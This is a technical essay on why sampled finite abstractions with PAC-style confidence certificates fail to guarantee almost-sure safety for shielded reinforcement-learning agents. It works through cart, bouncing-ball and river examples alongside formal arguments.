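# Why high-confidence sampled abstractions do not give almost-sure safety of shielded agents

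## What is a shield built from samples, and what counts as safe?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The learning program, called the agent, repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, and over time it learns a policy that earns high rewards. Nothing in this procedure keeps the agent out of dangerous states. During training it has to try actions to learn what they do, and even a fully trained agent may pick one that leads to harm. A shield lets the agent take only the actions judged safe in the current state. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a model of the environment, and it works regardless of what the agent has learned.

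*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea, which came from earlier work on reactive systems, to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve once the level has passed 93 litres. A level of 94 is safe in itself, but three seconds of inflow with no water leaving could fill the tank. A shield has to plan ahead because a violation that is one step away may already be unavoidable.

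*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two places to put a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The choice between them affects how well the agent learns but not the safety argument, since either way only actions that the shield permits reach the environment.

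### From a continuous system to a finite game

Many physical systems have infinitely many states, and a shield for such a system needs a finite model. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, built shields for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. Their running example is a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds a player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce removes a random 3 to 15 per cent of the ball's speed. The ball must never come to rest on the ground.

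The construction first divides the state space, here all combinations of height and velocity, into a grid of rectangular cells. For each cell and each action, it then lists the successors, which are the cells that can be reached in one control step from at least one state in the original cell. A neighbouring cell therefore counts as a successor even if only a single point leads to it.

The resulting finite model then becomes a game between two players. In each cell, Player 1 picks an action and Player 2 picks any successor of that cell under that action. Player 1 wins if the game never leaves the safe cells. Player 2 represents everything the agent does not control, including chance and the system's exact position inside its cell. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) replaces each probability distribution with its support,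 the set of outcomes that can occur at all. The game therefore treats a one-in-a-million successor the same as a certain one.

The winning region is the set of cells from which the finite model says the agent can stay safe for ever. In symbols, it is the largest set W of cells such that

C is in W exactly when C lies wholly in the safe states and there is some action a for which every successor of C under a is also in W.

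The definition of W refers to itself, but W is simple to compute. The algorithm starts with all cells that lie wholly inside the safe states and deletes every cell that has no action whose successors all remain in the set. Deleting cells may leave other cells without such an action, so the algorithm repeats this step until a round deletes nothing. It must stop because there are finitely many cells. The remaining cells form W, and in each of them the shield permits every action whose successors all lie in W.

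A toy example shows how the rounds work. A cart runs on a track from position 0 to position 5, and the track is unsafe from position 4 onwards. The track is divided into cells A to E, each one unit long. The action "left" moves the cart back by 0.8 (or to the buffer at 0, if that is closer), and "right" moves it forward by 0.8. The agent's action has no effect in two places. From position 3 onwards the track slopes down and the cart rolls forward by 0.7, and on a patch of ice between 2.45 and 2.55 it slides forward by 1.

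| Cell | Successors under "left" | Successors under "right" | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 to 1) | A | A, B | stays |
| B (1 to 2) | A, B | B, C | stays |
| C (2 to 3) | B, C, D | C, D | deleted in round 2 |
| D (3 to 4) | D, E | D, E | deleted in round 1 |
| E (4 to 5) | – | – | unsafe from the start |

The first round deletes cell D, because both of its actions may end in E. The second round deletes C, because both of its actions may end in D, which is no longer in the set. The third round deletes nothing, so the winning region is {A, B}. The shield permits both actions in A and only "left" in B.

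### Why the game's answer carries over to the real system

A complete abstraction is a finite model that records every successor of every cell and action, possibly with spurious ones added. For such a model Brorholt and colleagues state the following in 2023 as their Theorem 1. Let ν be a strategy that is safe in the finite game, and let [s] be the cell that contains state s. Then the strategy σ(s) = ν([s]), which treats every state of a cell alike, is safe in the real system. They give no proof, but the 2024 paper by Brorholt and colleagues contains the induction behind it. For the shield above it runs like this:

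1. The system is in a state s whose cell C belongs to the winning region W.
2. The shield permits an action a in C only if every recorded successor of C under a is in W.
3. The system moves to some real state s′, in a cell C′. Since the model is complete, C′ is among the recorded successors.
4. So C′ is in W. It lies in the safe states and has at least one permitted action, and the argument starts again from s′.

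Only the third line uses completeness. Without it, the list of successors in the second line may omit the cell the system has just reached. Spurious successors don't invalidate the argument, but they make the shield more restrictive, because each one gives an action another way to fail the test.

The same condition appears throughout the literature under other names. Alshiekh and colleagues require the abstraction to be conservative, and their correctness proof shows that a shielded run can break the specification only after the environment does something the abstraction ruled out. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ask that the finite model cover every concrete state and every one-step transition, and they list omitted transitions as one of four typical errors inexperienced model-builders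 make.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a system can be controllable even when no safe strategy exists on the grid. In the toy example, a cart anywhere in C off the ice can stay safe by going left, yet the deletion procedure removes the whole cell because ice covers a tenth of it. Brorholt and colleagues gave a more extreme example in 2024, in which a point circles an obstacle forever and never touches it. On a grid with cells one unit wide, the procedure removes every cell. Finer grids help but require more cells. Their shield for the bouncing ball needed 520,000 cells when they described the ball by height and velocity, but only 650 when they replaced height with mechanical energy, because energy stays constant in free flight and the cell boundaries then follow the motion.

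### Listing successors by simulation

All of this requires a complete list of successors, which is hard to get for hybrid systems. Deciding whether one cell of the bouncing-ball grid leads to another requires checking whether there is a height and velocity in the first cell, and possibly a moment of impact and a damping factor between 0.85 and 0.97, that put the ball in the second cell 0.1 seconds later. For the ball, this is a question about polynomials, which an algorithm can settle, although its running time may grow doubly exponentially. If the dynamics involve, for instance, trigonometric functions, the question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

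One way to avoid missing successors is to compute a region that certainly contains all of them but may be too large, which keeps the abstraction complete. Brorholt and colleagues did this in 2023 with the tool JuliaReach, and after 41 hours they obtained a bouncing-ball shield that is safe by construction. With a coarser time step, the computation took a little over 24 hours, but the result classed the ball's initial state as unsafe, so there was no usable shield.

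Their alternative took 19 minutes on the same grid, with four points per dimension. For each cell and each action, it does the following:

1. Place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, which makes n^k points for a system with k dimensions (16 points for the ball when n = 4).
2. From each point, apply the action and simulate the system for one control period.
3. Record the cell in which each simulation ends. These cells are the successors.

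The game and the deletion procedure then run as before, but randomness needs separate treatment. In 2023 the team either sampled the random quantities systematically, as if they were extra dimensions, or used the worst value where they knew it, such as the bounce that slows the ball most. In *UPPAAL COSHY*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe the team's later tool, which lets the simulator draw random values and repeats each simulation m times. They note that this may miss corner cases. The tool also uses sample points to decide whether a cell is safe to begin with. This check is exact when an unsafe state is a separate mode of the model (the ball has "stopped") and approximate otherwise.

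This procedure produces a sampled abstraction, a finite model that records only the successors seen in simulations. If the simulator is numerically sound, every recorded successor is real, because a simulated run ended in that cell. But the model may well omit other real successors, which we call missed successors. A successor is missed when the part of a cell that leads to it falls between the sample points, or when the random draws never produce that outcome.

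Fewer successors make the test for keeping a cell easier to pass. The winning region of a sampled abstraction is therefore at least as large as that of the exact model, and its shield permits at least as many actions. On the cart track, with n = 4 and the outermost points at the edges of the cell, as in UPPAAL COSHY, the points in C are 2.00, 2.33, 2.67 and just under 3. None of them is on the ice, so the simulations of "left" end in B and C but never in D, and C passes the test in every round. The winning region grows to {A, B, C}, and the shield now lets the cart go right from B.

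A cart at 1.67 that does so moves to 2.47, on the ice. The next two steps take it to 3.47 and then to 4.17, past the edge of the safe track. The simulations for cell B included the first of these moves, but the algorithm recorded only that it ended in C. A larger n may not fix this in a given cell. Three points would have included 2.50, which is on the ice, but six would again have missed the ice.

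Theorem 1 therefore no longer applies, because it assumes a strategy that is safe in the complete game, and a strategy computed from samples may not be. In the 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues call the resulting strategy "not necessarily safe". They still expect it to do well in practice, because more samples make the approximation more accurate and the abstraction often tolerates small errors. Most of their tests found no violation. Missing a successor in the winning region changes nothing, because the shield would have permitted the action even if that successor had been listed. Only missed successors outside the region are harmful, and a count of all missed successors does not show how many of these there are.

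Peper and colleagues include sampling among their methods for building transitions, and say it gives a statistical guarantee rather than an exhaustive one. A statistical guarantee involves two probabilities, the probability of reaching a successor that was never sampled and the probability that the samples were unrepresentative. Both kinds of guarantee hold only for the simulator or model used to compute the shield.

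### Levels of safety

"Safe" has at least three meanings in this literature. Sure safety means that no possible run ever reaches an unsafe state. Almost-sure safety means that a run has zero probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Finite-horizon safety means that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is bounded, for instance at most 1 per cent within 1,000 steps.

Sure safety is the strongest of these and implies almost-sure safety. The two differ when a violation is possible but has probability zero. Suppose an action sends the cart to a uniformly random point on a stretch of track, and only the exact point 2.5 is unsafe. The cart could land there, so the system is not surely safe, but the probability of this is zero, so the system is almost surely safe. In a model with finitely many states, this difference disappears. Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi (2013), in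 *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes*, report as a known fact that a safety objective can be won surely exactly when it can be won almost surely. This is because any violation happens after finitely many steps. If each of those steps has positive probability, so does the whole path, and any possible violation therefore has positive probability.

They also include limit-sure winning, which requires that for every tolerance above zero, some strategy keeps the probability of violation below it. For safety in finite models, this is equivalent to the other two notions, so if strategies can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero, some strategy makes it zero. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) extends the equivalence to games in which a team plays against an opponent. It decides all three by computing the largest set of safe states that the team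 can keep the game inside, much as in the deletion procedure above.

Almost-sure safety is equivalent to finite-horizon safety with a bound of zero for every T, because any violation has to occur at some finite step. A positive bound is much weaker and covers only the first T steps. Könighofer and colleagues explain that people accept it because even very improbable failures tend to happen eventually over an unlimited time, so a shield that had to exclude them would be nearly as restrictive as one with absolute guarantees. They suggest basing the horizon on the application, for example on the length of a mission or the expected battery life.

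By Theorem 1, a shield computed from a complete abstraction guarantees sure safety from every state in the winning region. Shields can also be designed for safety over a finite horizon. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute the probability of a violation within h steps for each state and action, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. They permit the action if this probability is below a threshold. Their sample code uses 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05.

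Such a threshold applies to each decision separately and does not by itself bound the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent with four steps left that can choose, at each step, a harmless action or one that fails with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the risk from that step onward is still only 0.1 if the agent then chooses only harmless actions. An agent that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

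## What does the sampling certificate say?

A sampled abstraction may lack successors, and engineers cannot tell which ones from the finished model. If they pick the simulated states at random, however, they can bound how much is missing with a sampling certificate, which guarantees with confidence 1−δ that the missed measure is at most ε. Here 1−δ and ε are probabilities of different events.

### Two probabilities

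Guarantees of this kind have "two nested probability layers", according to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that verify and control systems from data.

The inner layer concerns a single step, in which we draw a new state from the sampling distribution, apply the action and let the system run for one control period. The missed measure is the probability that this step ends in a cell the abstraction does not list as a successor. This probability also accounts for any randomness in the step, such as the bouncing ball losing a random part of its speed.

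The outer layer of the certificate concerns the random samples used to build the abstraction. These samples can miss a large part of a cell, and δ bounds the probability that the missed part has measure greater than ε.

The cart from the previous section shows the difference. Ice covers a tenth of cell C, and a cart on the ice slides into D whatever the agent does. Under uniform sampling, the points in C from which "left" leads to D therefore have measure 0.1. Suppose an engineer simulates "left" from 44 random points in C. Each point misses the ice with probability 0.9, so all of them miss it with probability 0.9⁴⁴, just under 0.01. If a hundred engineers each build an abstraction this way, about one of the abstractions will omit D. The measure it misses is 0.1, however long the cart runs.

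The samples are drawn once, and the outcome is fixed from then on. The confidence describes how often the procedure succeeds over many repetitions. It is not the probability that a particular finished abstraction is good, which would also depend on how likely different systems were to begin with. For someone who does not know how the draw turned out, the probability that a single fresh step leads to a missed successor is at most δ + ε.

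### How many samples does one successor need?

The simplest certificate covers one cell, one action and one successor that somebody has named before the sampling starts. Let p be the measure of that successor, meaning the probability that a random state of the cell leads to it under the action. A single sample misses it with probability 1−p. The samples are independent, so N of them all miss it with probability (1−p)^N. For a successor of measure at least ε, this is at most (1−ε)^N, which in turn is at most e^(−εN). The probability of missing the successor therefore stays below δ as soon as

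N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

For ε = δ = 0.01, 461 samples are enough. Lowering δ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the requirement to about 2,300 samples, whereas lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁰ instead raises it to 46 billion. Samari and colleagues find the same pattern in a more general theorem, where the number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/δ but in proportion to 1/ε. Very high confidence therefore takes relatively few samples and does not imply a small ε. Samari and colleagues add that no finite number of samples makes ε zero, so rare violations remain possible, including critical ones.

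### From one cell to the whole grid

A shield relies on every entry in the model, and each entry is another chance for the sampling to go wrong. The usual remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of m events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total below δ, one allows each event only δ/m, and the requirement becomes

N ≥ ln(m/δ) / ε.

A grid of 900,000 cells with two actions, of the same order as the bouncing-ball grids described earlier, has 1.8 million cell-action pairs. Suppose that each pair has one successor that matters, and that the overall δ is 0.01. Each pair may then fail with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, and ln(m/δ) is about 19. For ε = 10⁻⁴, this means about 190,000 random samples per pair, or 342 billion simulations in total. The number per pair is large mainly because ε is small, since going from one pair to 1.8 million only multiplies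 it by about four.

Brorholt and colleagues simulated the ball from only 16 states per cell. For 16 random samples per pair, solving (1−ε)¹⁶ = 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ gives ε ≈ 0.7. With 99 per cent confidence for the whole grid, the samples therefore guarantee finding a given successor only if the states leading to it fill at least 70 per cent of the cell. For a single pair alone, the figure would be 25 per cent. Their computation took 19 minutes. If running time grew in proportion to the number of samples, 190,000 per pair would take about five months.

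Naming one successor per pair is a simplification, since nobody knows in advance which successors exist. The bound can be extended to all successors of measure ε or more. When the system is deterministic and each state leads to exactly one cell, the measures of a pair's successors add up to 1, so at most 1/ε of them can be this large. Including them all in the union bound raises the requirement in the example from 190,000 to about 282,000 samples.

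Even then, the total missed measure may exceed ε, because many small successors can add up, so bounding the total needs a different argument. Suppose a tenth of a cell is divided among 10,000 successors, each with measure 0.00001. After 282,000 samples, each still has a 6 per cent chance of being missing from the model. The expected missed measure is about 0.006, or sixty times ε, although every successor of measure ε or more is probably in the model.

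### Why a lattice gives no ε

These calculations all require independent random samples, but Brorholt and colleagues place their points on a regular lattice that is the same every time, so there is no random draw for the confidence to refer to. In cell C, four random points would miss the ice with probability 0.66, while the four lattice points always miss it.

The number of lattice points also does not limit the missed measure, because a set of states can avoid all 16 points and still fill almost the entire cell. The value of 0.7 above therefore applies to a hypothetical version of the shield that samples randomly, and the actual shield has no ε. Repeating each simulation with new random values, as UPPAAL COSHY does, supports a statement about the chance outcomes from the lattice points, but not about the states between them.

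Samari and colleagues explain that grid sampling can still support guarantees if a Lipschitz constant is known. This constant bounds how much a result can change when the starting state changes. The guarantee then depends on that constant, and for a deterministic system it needs neither ε nor δ.

### A certificate for every cell and action

Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021), in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, gave a formal definition of what a randomly sampled abstraction achieves. They started from the alternating simulation relation, a standard way of saying that a controller designed for a finite model also works on the real system. For a grid, it requires that

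1. every initial cell contains an initial state of the real system;
2. the output of each cell, here its centre, lies within a fixed distance of every state in the cell;
3. for every state in a cell and every action available there, the real system has a matching action whose outcome always lies in a listed successor of the cell.

The third condition is the completeness requirement from the previous section. The probably approximately correct (PAC) alternating simulation relation weakens it. As in PAC learning, "probably" refers to the confidence 1−δ and "approximately" to the tolerance ε. Let n be the number of cells and k the number of actions. For each cell and action, the relation requires, with confidence at least 1 − δ/(nk) over the samples, that a new random state of the cell leads to a listed successor with probability at least 1−ε.

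By the union bound, all nk entries meet this tolerance simultaneously with confidence at least 1−δ. The bound divides only δ among the entries, so each cell-action pair may have a missed measure of up to ε.

To bound the total for one entry, Devonport and colleagues consider every possible set of missed successors. If the missed cells have a combined measure above ε, then all the samples avoided a set of that measure, and N samples do so with probability below (1−ε)^N. With n cells there are 2ⁿ such sets. Applying the union bound to all of them gives

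N ≥ (1/ε) · (n ln 2 + ln(nk/δ)).

The example is a ship that must dock within two minutes without hitting two obstacles. Its state consists of two coordinates and a heading. With 15 intervals per dimension, the grid has 3,375 cells, and there are 64 combinations of control inputs. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires 23,655 samples per cell and input combination, or about 5 billion simulations in total. Building the model took 18 hours.

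The term n ln 2 accounts for 99 per cent of the samples. Covering only one named successor per entry would take 261. The term is so large because the proof allows for any collection of cells on the grid that might be missing, including cells the ship could never reach in five seconds. Devonport and colleagues list a smaller bound as future work and suggest using knowledge about which transitions are possible. For example, if each entry's successors were known to lie among ten particular cells, 331 samples would be enough. Without such knowledge, the formula requires 6.2 billion samples per pair on the grid of 900,000 cells at ε = 10⁻⁴.

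The paper also contains a refinement theorem, which carries a controller from the finite model over to the real system, but only for specifications with a bounded number of steps. If a controller meets such a specification in the finite model, then, with confidence 1−δ, a run of m steps on the real system meets an approximate version of it with probability at least (1−ε)^m. The theorem does not cover staying safe forever, which is what the winning region is about.

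For the ship, two minutes is 24 five-second steps, and 0.9²⁴ is about 0.08. The theorem therefore guarantees a success rate of only about 8 per cent, although it does so with 99.9999 per cent confidence. This is a lower bound, and the real rate may be far higher. Both runs shown in the paper reach the dock and avoid the obstacles.

The theorem's guarantee is also approximate. Each state of the run may differ from an acceptable one by up to the distance in the second condition, which is 1 in the example. The obstacles are 0.5 wide, so every point inside them is within 1 of a safe point. Read literally, the relaxed specification does not rule out a collision. A shield avoids this problem by starting only from cells that lie wholly inside the safe states.

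A more serious objection is that the factor (1−ε)^m treats each state of a run as a new random draw from its cell. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2022), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, point out that samples of single steps support a guarantee only for another step that starts from the same distribution. The second state of a run generally has a different distribution, because the system's motion produced it. In *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (2024), the same researchers conclude that the method of Devonport and colleagues violates the assumptions of its own PAC bound when it chains steps together. This objection doesn't affect the bound for one fresh step, but the bound for a run needs a further assumption about which states the run visits.

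Coppola et al. (2024) sample whole runs instead. They draw a starting state and a sequence of actions at random, and ε bounds the probability that the resulting run, which has a fixed length, shows behaviour absent from the model. In an example with a car that has to climb a hill, one million runs gave ε = 0.00075 for random actions. A controller, however, chooses its actions deliberately and could pick the one sequence that leads to unseen behaviour, so they multiply the bound by the number of possible sequences, which raises it to 0.024. The value of ε depends on what was random in the sampling, and it has to change when an agent takes over one of the random choices.

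### A certificate for the whole state space

Peper and colleagues sample from the whole state space instead of sampling each cell separately. They treat systems with a fixed controller, so there are no actions to choose and a transition is a pair of cells. Their procedure draws a state uniformly, simulates one step and records the transition. After N draws, the missing mass is the total probability of all unrecorded transitions. This is again a missed measure, but for the whole state space.

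While working on the Enigma ciphers, I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate the probability that the next draw is a transition not yet seen, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. Their estimate is c₁/N, where N is the number of draws and c₁ is the number of transitions that occur exactly once in the sample. If one draw is removed, its transition is missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. So c₁/N is the share of draws that would have been new given the others, which makes it a natural estimate of that probability. On average, it is too high by at most 1/N, whatever the distribution.

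A single sample can deviate from the average, so a certificate needs a safety margin. Peper and colleagues use a bound by David McAllester and Robert Schapire. With confidence at least 1−δ, the missing mass is at most

c₁/N + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/N).

The second term does not depend on the system. At δ = 0.01 it is about 10.9/√N, so certifying ε = 0.01 takes at least 1.19 million draws even if every recorded transition occurs many times. Halving ε requires four times as many draws, and ε = 10⁻⁴ would require about 12 billion. Some such margin is hard to avoid. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator of the missing mass is consistent for every distribution, where consistent means that the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1 as the sample grows.

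In the case studies, the procedure draws batches of 1,000 states until the bound falls below ε = 0.01, with δ = 0.01. The first system is artificial, with two dimensions and 100 × 100 equal cells, and it needed 1,439 batches, or about 1.4 million draws. At that point the margin was 0.0091, which leaves 0.0009 for c₁/N, so about 1,320 transitions must have occurred exactly once. The best estimate of the missing mass, c₁/N, is thus about a tenth of the certified bound.

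Peper and colleagues interpret the certificate in terms of significant transitions, those with a probability of at least ε. If the total missing mass is below ε, no significant transition can be missing from the model. This is correct, but the case study has no significant transitions. Each of the 10,000 cells covers 0.0001 of the state space, and a transition can be no more probable than the cell it starts from, so every transition has a probability of at most a hundredth of ε. The claim would therefore hold even for a model with no transitions.

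The same is true of the paper's other examples. The mountain car, a standard benchmark, also has 10,000 cells with ε = 0.01. The unicycle model has 216,000 cells, each covering less than 0.000005 of the space. The worked example that introduces the method has a grid of 1,000 cells and a threshold of 0.1.

The bound on the total is informative, but it applies to the state space as a whole. A missing mass just below 0.01 is equivalent to nearly 100 of the 10,000 cells, so the certificate alone does not rule out a model that lacks every transition out of 99 cells. Such cells would be dangerous in a shield, because a cell with no listed successors has none outside the winning region and therefore passes the test automatically.

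Such an extreme gap is very unlikely in practice, since each cell received 144 draws on average. By the union bound, the same 1.4 million draws include, with 99 per cent confidence, one named successor of every cell, provided that it takes up at least 9.6 per cent of the cell. Smaller successors may be missing anywhere on the grid. A comparable guarantee from the whole-space certificate would require more than a trillion draws, because ε for the whole space would have to be 0.00001 to keep the missed measure below 0.1 in every cell.

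For the unicycle, the missing mass is probably close to the limit. The procedure stopped after 19,342 batches, when the margin was 0.0025, so c₁/N was about 0.0075. About 145,000 transitions, roughly a tenth of those in the model, had occurred only once. The estimated missing mass is equivalent to roughly 1,600 cells.

### What remains outside the certificate

Even a missed measure of exactly zero would not guarantee that the abstraction is complete, because a single point can make a cell a successor, and a single point usually has measure zero. In a 2022 example from Coppola and colleagues, the state is a number between 0 and 1. The lowest cell runs from 0 to 1/16, and one of its successors, the cell from 1/4 to 1/2, can be reached only from the point 0. Uniform sampling has zero probability of hitting that point, so with probability 1 the model lacks this successor, however many samples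 there are.

More often, a missing transition has a positive but unknown probability. Peper and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the samples whether it is impossible or just rare. They could certify a complete list if ε were smaller than the probability of the rarest transition, but nobody knows that probability without a model of the system.

The table lists what follows from a sampling certificate with parameters ε and δ when there is no further information about the system.

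| Statement | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| One step from a new random state leads to a missed successor with probability at most ε | Yes, with confidence 1−δ, if the state comes from the sampling distribution |
| The model contains every successor of measure greater than ε | Yes, with confidence 1−δ, but there may be no successors that large |
| The missed measure is at most ε in each cell | Only if the certificate treats each cell and action separately |
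| The missed successors are harmless to the shield | No |
| The bound ε holds at every step of a run | No, because the run may visit other states than the sampling did |
| The abstraction is complete | No |
| The shielded agent stays safe for ever, surely or almost surely | No |

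## Why can one missed successor defeat almost-sure safety?

A single possible path to a violation rules out almost-sure safety, which requires the agent to stay safe forever with probability one. The path has finitely many steps, so in a process with finitely many states it has positive probability. For example, if its steps have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.000001, the agent follows it with probability 0.00000005, their product. The probability of staying safe forever is then at most 0.99999995.

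Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* that almost-sure safety depends only on the support of each distribution, meaning which transitions have nonzero probability. According to *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014), the set of states from which an agent can achieve almost-sure safety also depends only on the supports. Changing a transition probability from 0.1 to 0.000001 does not change this set, but changing it from 0.000001 to zero may enlarge it. A sampling certificate bounds the total probability of the missing transitions but does not establish whether there are any.

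Chatterjee and colleagues use a card game to show when sampling can give a certain answer. A player has to name the one card that has been removed from a deck of 52. She may look at the top card and shuffle it back in as often as she likes. Once she has seen 51 different cards, she can name the missing one with certainty, because she knew from the start that exactly one card was missing. An engineer who samples successors doesn't know how many there are, so a cell that hasn't turned up in a million simulations may still be a successor.

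### From a missed successor to a violation

Suppose that D is a missed successor of cell C under action a. The shielded agent breaks the safety rule with positive probability if

1. the run reaches C with positive probability,
2. the shield permits a there, and the agent picks it with positive probability,
3. the step then ends in D with positive probability, and
4. the run goes on from D to an unsafe state with positive probability.

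Let r, q, m and u be these four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events. All four events happen with probability rqmu, which is positive, so the probability of staying safe forever is at most 1 − rqmu. The argument also works for hybrid systems, where a single run usually has probability zero, because it uses probabilities of sets of runs.

The certificate bounds only m, and only if the state in C comes from the sampling distribution. Even then, it only keeps m below ε, so m can still be positive.

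The converse also holds if the engineers have correctly identified the cells that lie wholly inside the safe states. By the induction behind Theorem 1, a run stays inside the winning region of the sampled abstraction as long as every step leads to a recorded successor, so it can leave only through a missed successor. There are countably many combinations of a time step, a cell, an action and a successor, so if violations have positive probability, at least one combination accounts for a positive part of that probability. The shielded agent is thus almost surely safe exactly when no missed successor meets all four conditions.

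A shield should work regardless of what the agent has learned, so its guarantee has to cover agents that enter C and pick a, even though a particular agent may never do both.

The cart from the first section meets all the conditions, because the sampled shield lets it go right from B. Suppose the cart starts at a uniformly random position in B and the agent goes right with probability 0.5. If the cart goes right from a position between 1.65 and 1.75, it lands on the ice, slides into D and rolls past the edge of the safe track. This happens within three steps with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the ice were 0.000001 wide, hardly any engineer would find it by sampling and the probability would fall to 0.0000005, but the cart would still not be almost surely safe.

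How far the probability of staying safe falls below one depends on whether the run can settle somewhere without a leak. Under continuity conditions, *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) shows that a process can stay in a set forever with non-zero probability only if the set contains an absorbing part, which the process need never leave once inside. The cart example has such a part, since the cart can stand at the buffer forever. A region in which every step leaks with probability at least one in a billion has none, so the probability of staying in it forever is zero. Absorbing sets are also central to *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012), which notes that the known error bounds for grid approximations grow in proportion to the number of steps, so they do not carry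 over directly to an infinite horizon.

### How the game solver spreads an omission

As *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) describes, the deletion procedure works backwards from each state that has lost its last safe action to that state's predecessors. A missed successor can prevent this process from starting, and every cell that the procedure would have deleted as a result stays in the winning region.

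Suppose an agent controls a boat on a pond that drains into a river. On the pond, the agent can stay moored or cast off. Once the boat is on the river, the current carries it downstream through 100 cells, one per step, without moving it sideways, and the agent can only let it drift. After cell 100, the boat goes over a weir if it is in the 1% of the river's width nearest the left bank. Otherwise, it drifts into a harbour, where it is safe for ever. Suppose also that the samples for cell 100 all miss that strip, and that the rest of the model is complete.

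| Cell | Complete model | Model without the step from river cell 100 to the weir |
|---|---|---|
| Pond | winning, but only "stay" permitted | winning, both actions permitted |
| River cells 1 to 99 | deleted in rounds 100 to 2 | winning |
| River cell 100 | deleted in round 1 | winning |
| Harbour | winning | winning |
| Weir | unsafe from the start | unsafe from the start |

A single missing entry in one cell's successor list has added 100 cells to the winning region. The other 99 cells have correct successor lists, and the game solver's answer is correct for the model it received.

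This model satisfies a certificate that the missed measure is at most 0.01 for every cell and action. The missed measure is exactly 0.01 in river cell 100 and zero everywhere else, so it averages about 0.0001 over all 103 cells. Neither the bound nor the average shows how many cells the winning region wrongly includes, since a river of 10,000 cells would add 10,000 false cells at the same ε.

If the boat enters the river at a uniformly random distance from the bank, casting off sends it over the weir with probability 0.01. The violation comes 101 steps after the boat leaves its mooring, and the agent has no choice during the last 100. The shield's harmful decision is to permit casting off in the pond, whose successors are all on the list, so an engineer who checked only the cells where the agent has a choice would find nothing wrong.

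In the complete model, the cells from which the agent cannot guarantee safety form the attractor of the unsafe set. *Shielded Analysis* (2026) divides this attractor into shells. In the example, each river cell is a separate shell, and the missing entry belongs to the cell next to the weir. An omission further upstream would cause fewer errors. If the model lacked only the step from river cell 50 to 51, the procedure would still delete cells 51 to 100 and would wrongly keep only the first 50.

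### Omissions that do no harm

If every missed successor lies inside the true winning region, which is the region computed from the complete model, then the sampled shield is identical to the complete model's shield. In the complete model, the deletion procedure deletes a cell when each of its actions has a successor that is unsafe or already deleted. Those successors lie outside the true winning region, so the sampled abstraction records them, and the procedure deletes the same cells there, round by round. Both models therefore end with the same region and permitted actions, so Theorem 1 gives sure safety even though the sampled model is incomplete.

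This helps explain why sampled shields can work well. In the shields that Brorholt and colleagues computed in 2023 for the bouncing ball and a random walk, most cells either lie outside the winning region or permit both actions. Only a small area forces the agent to take one action. Well inside the winning region, a slightly incomplete list of successors is unlikely to matter because the neighbouring cells are also winning.

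However, engineers can't easily check that an omission is harmless, because they know only the winning region of the sampled abstraction. In the river example, suppose the model also lacked river cell 1 as a successor of the pond. This omission would look harmless when the cell is compared with the computed region, which contains all 100 river cells even though none of them is actually winning.

Missing a successor outside the true region is harmless if the sampled model already forbids the action for another reason. For example, if an action can lead to two different losing cells, recording either one is enough to forbid it. Leaving the computed region also does not always lead to a violation, because the procedure deletes a cell if some of its states are in danger, and the run may be in one of the cell's other states.

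Missed successors of measure zero can rule out sure safety without ruling out almost-sure safety. If the ice on the cart's track shrank to the single point 2.5, a cart starting at exactly 1.7 and going right would still end up past the edge, but a cart starting at a uniformly random position in B would almost surely miss the ice.

The icy point must have probability zero in the running system, not just under the sampling distribution. Every cart that reaches the buffer stops at exactly position 0. The sampled shield then permits three moves to the right, which take the cart to exactly 2.4. If the icy point were at 2.4, uniform samples from C would miss it with probability 1, but the agent could reach it with positive probability.

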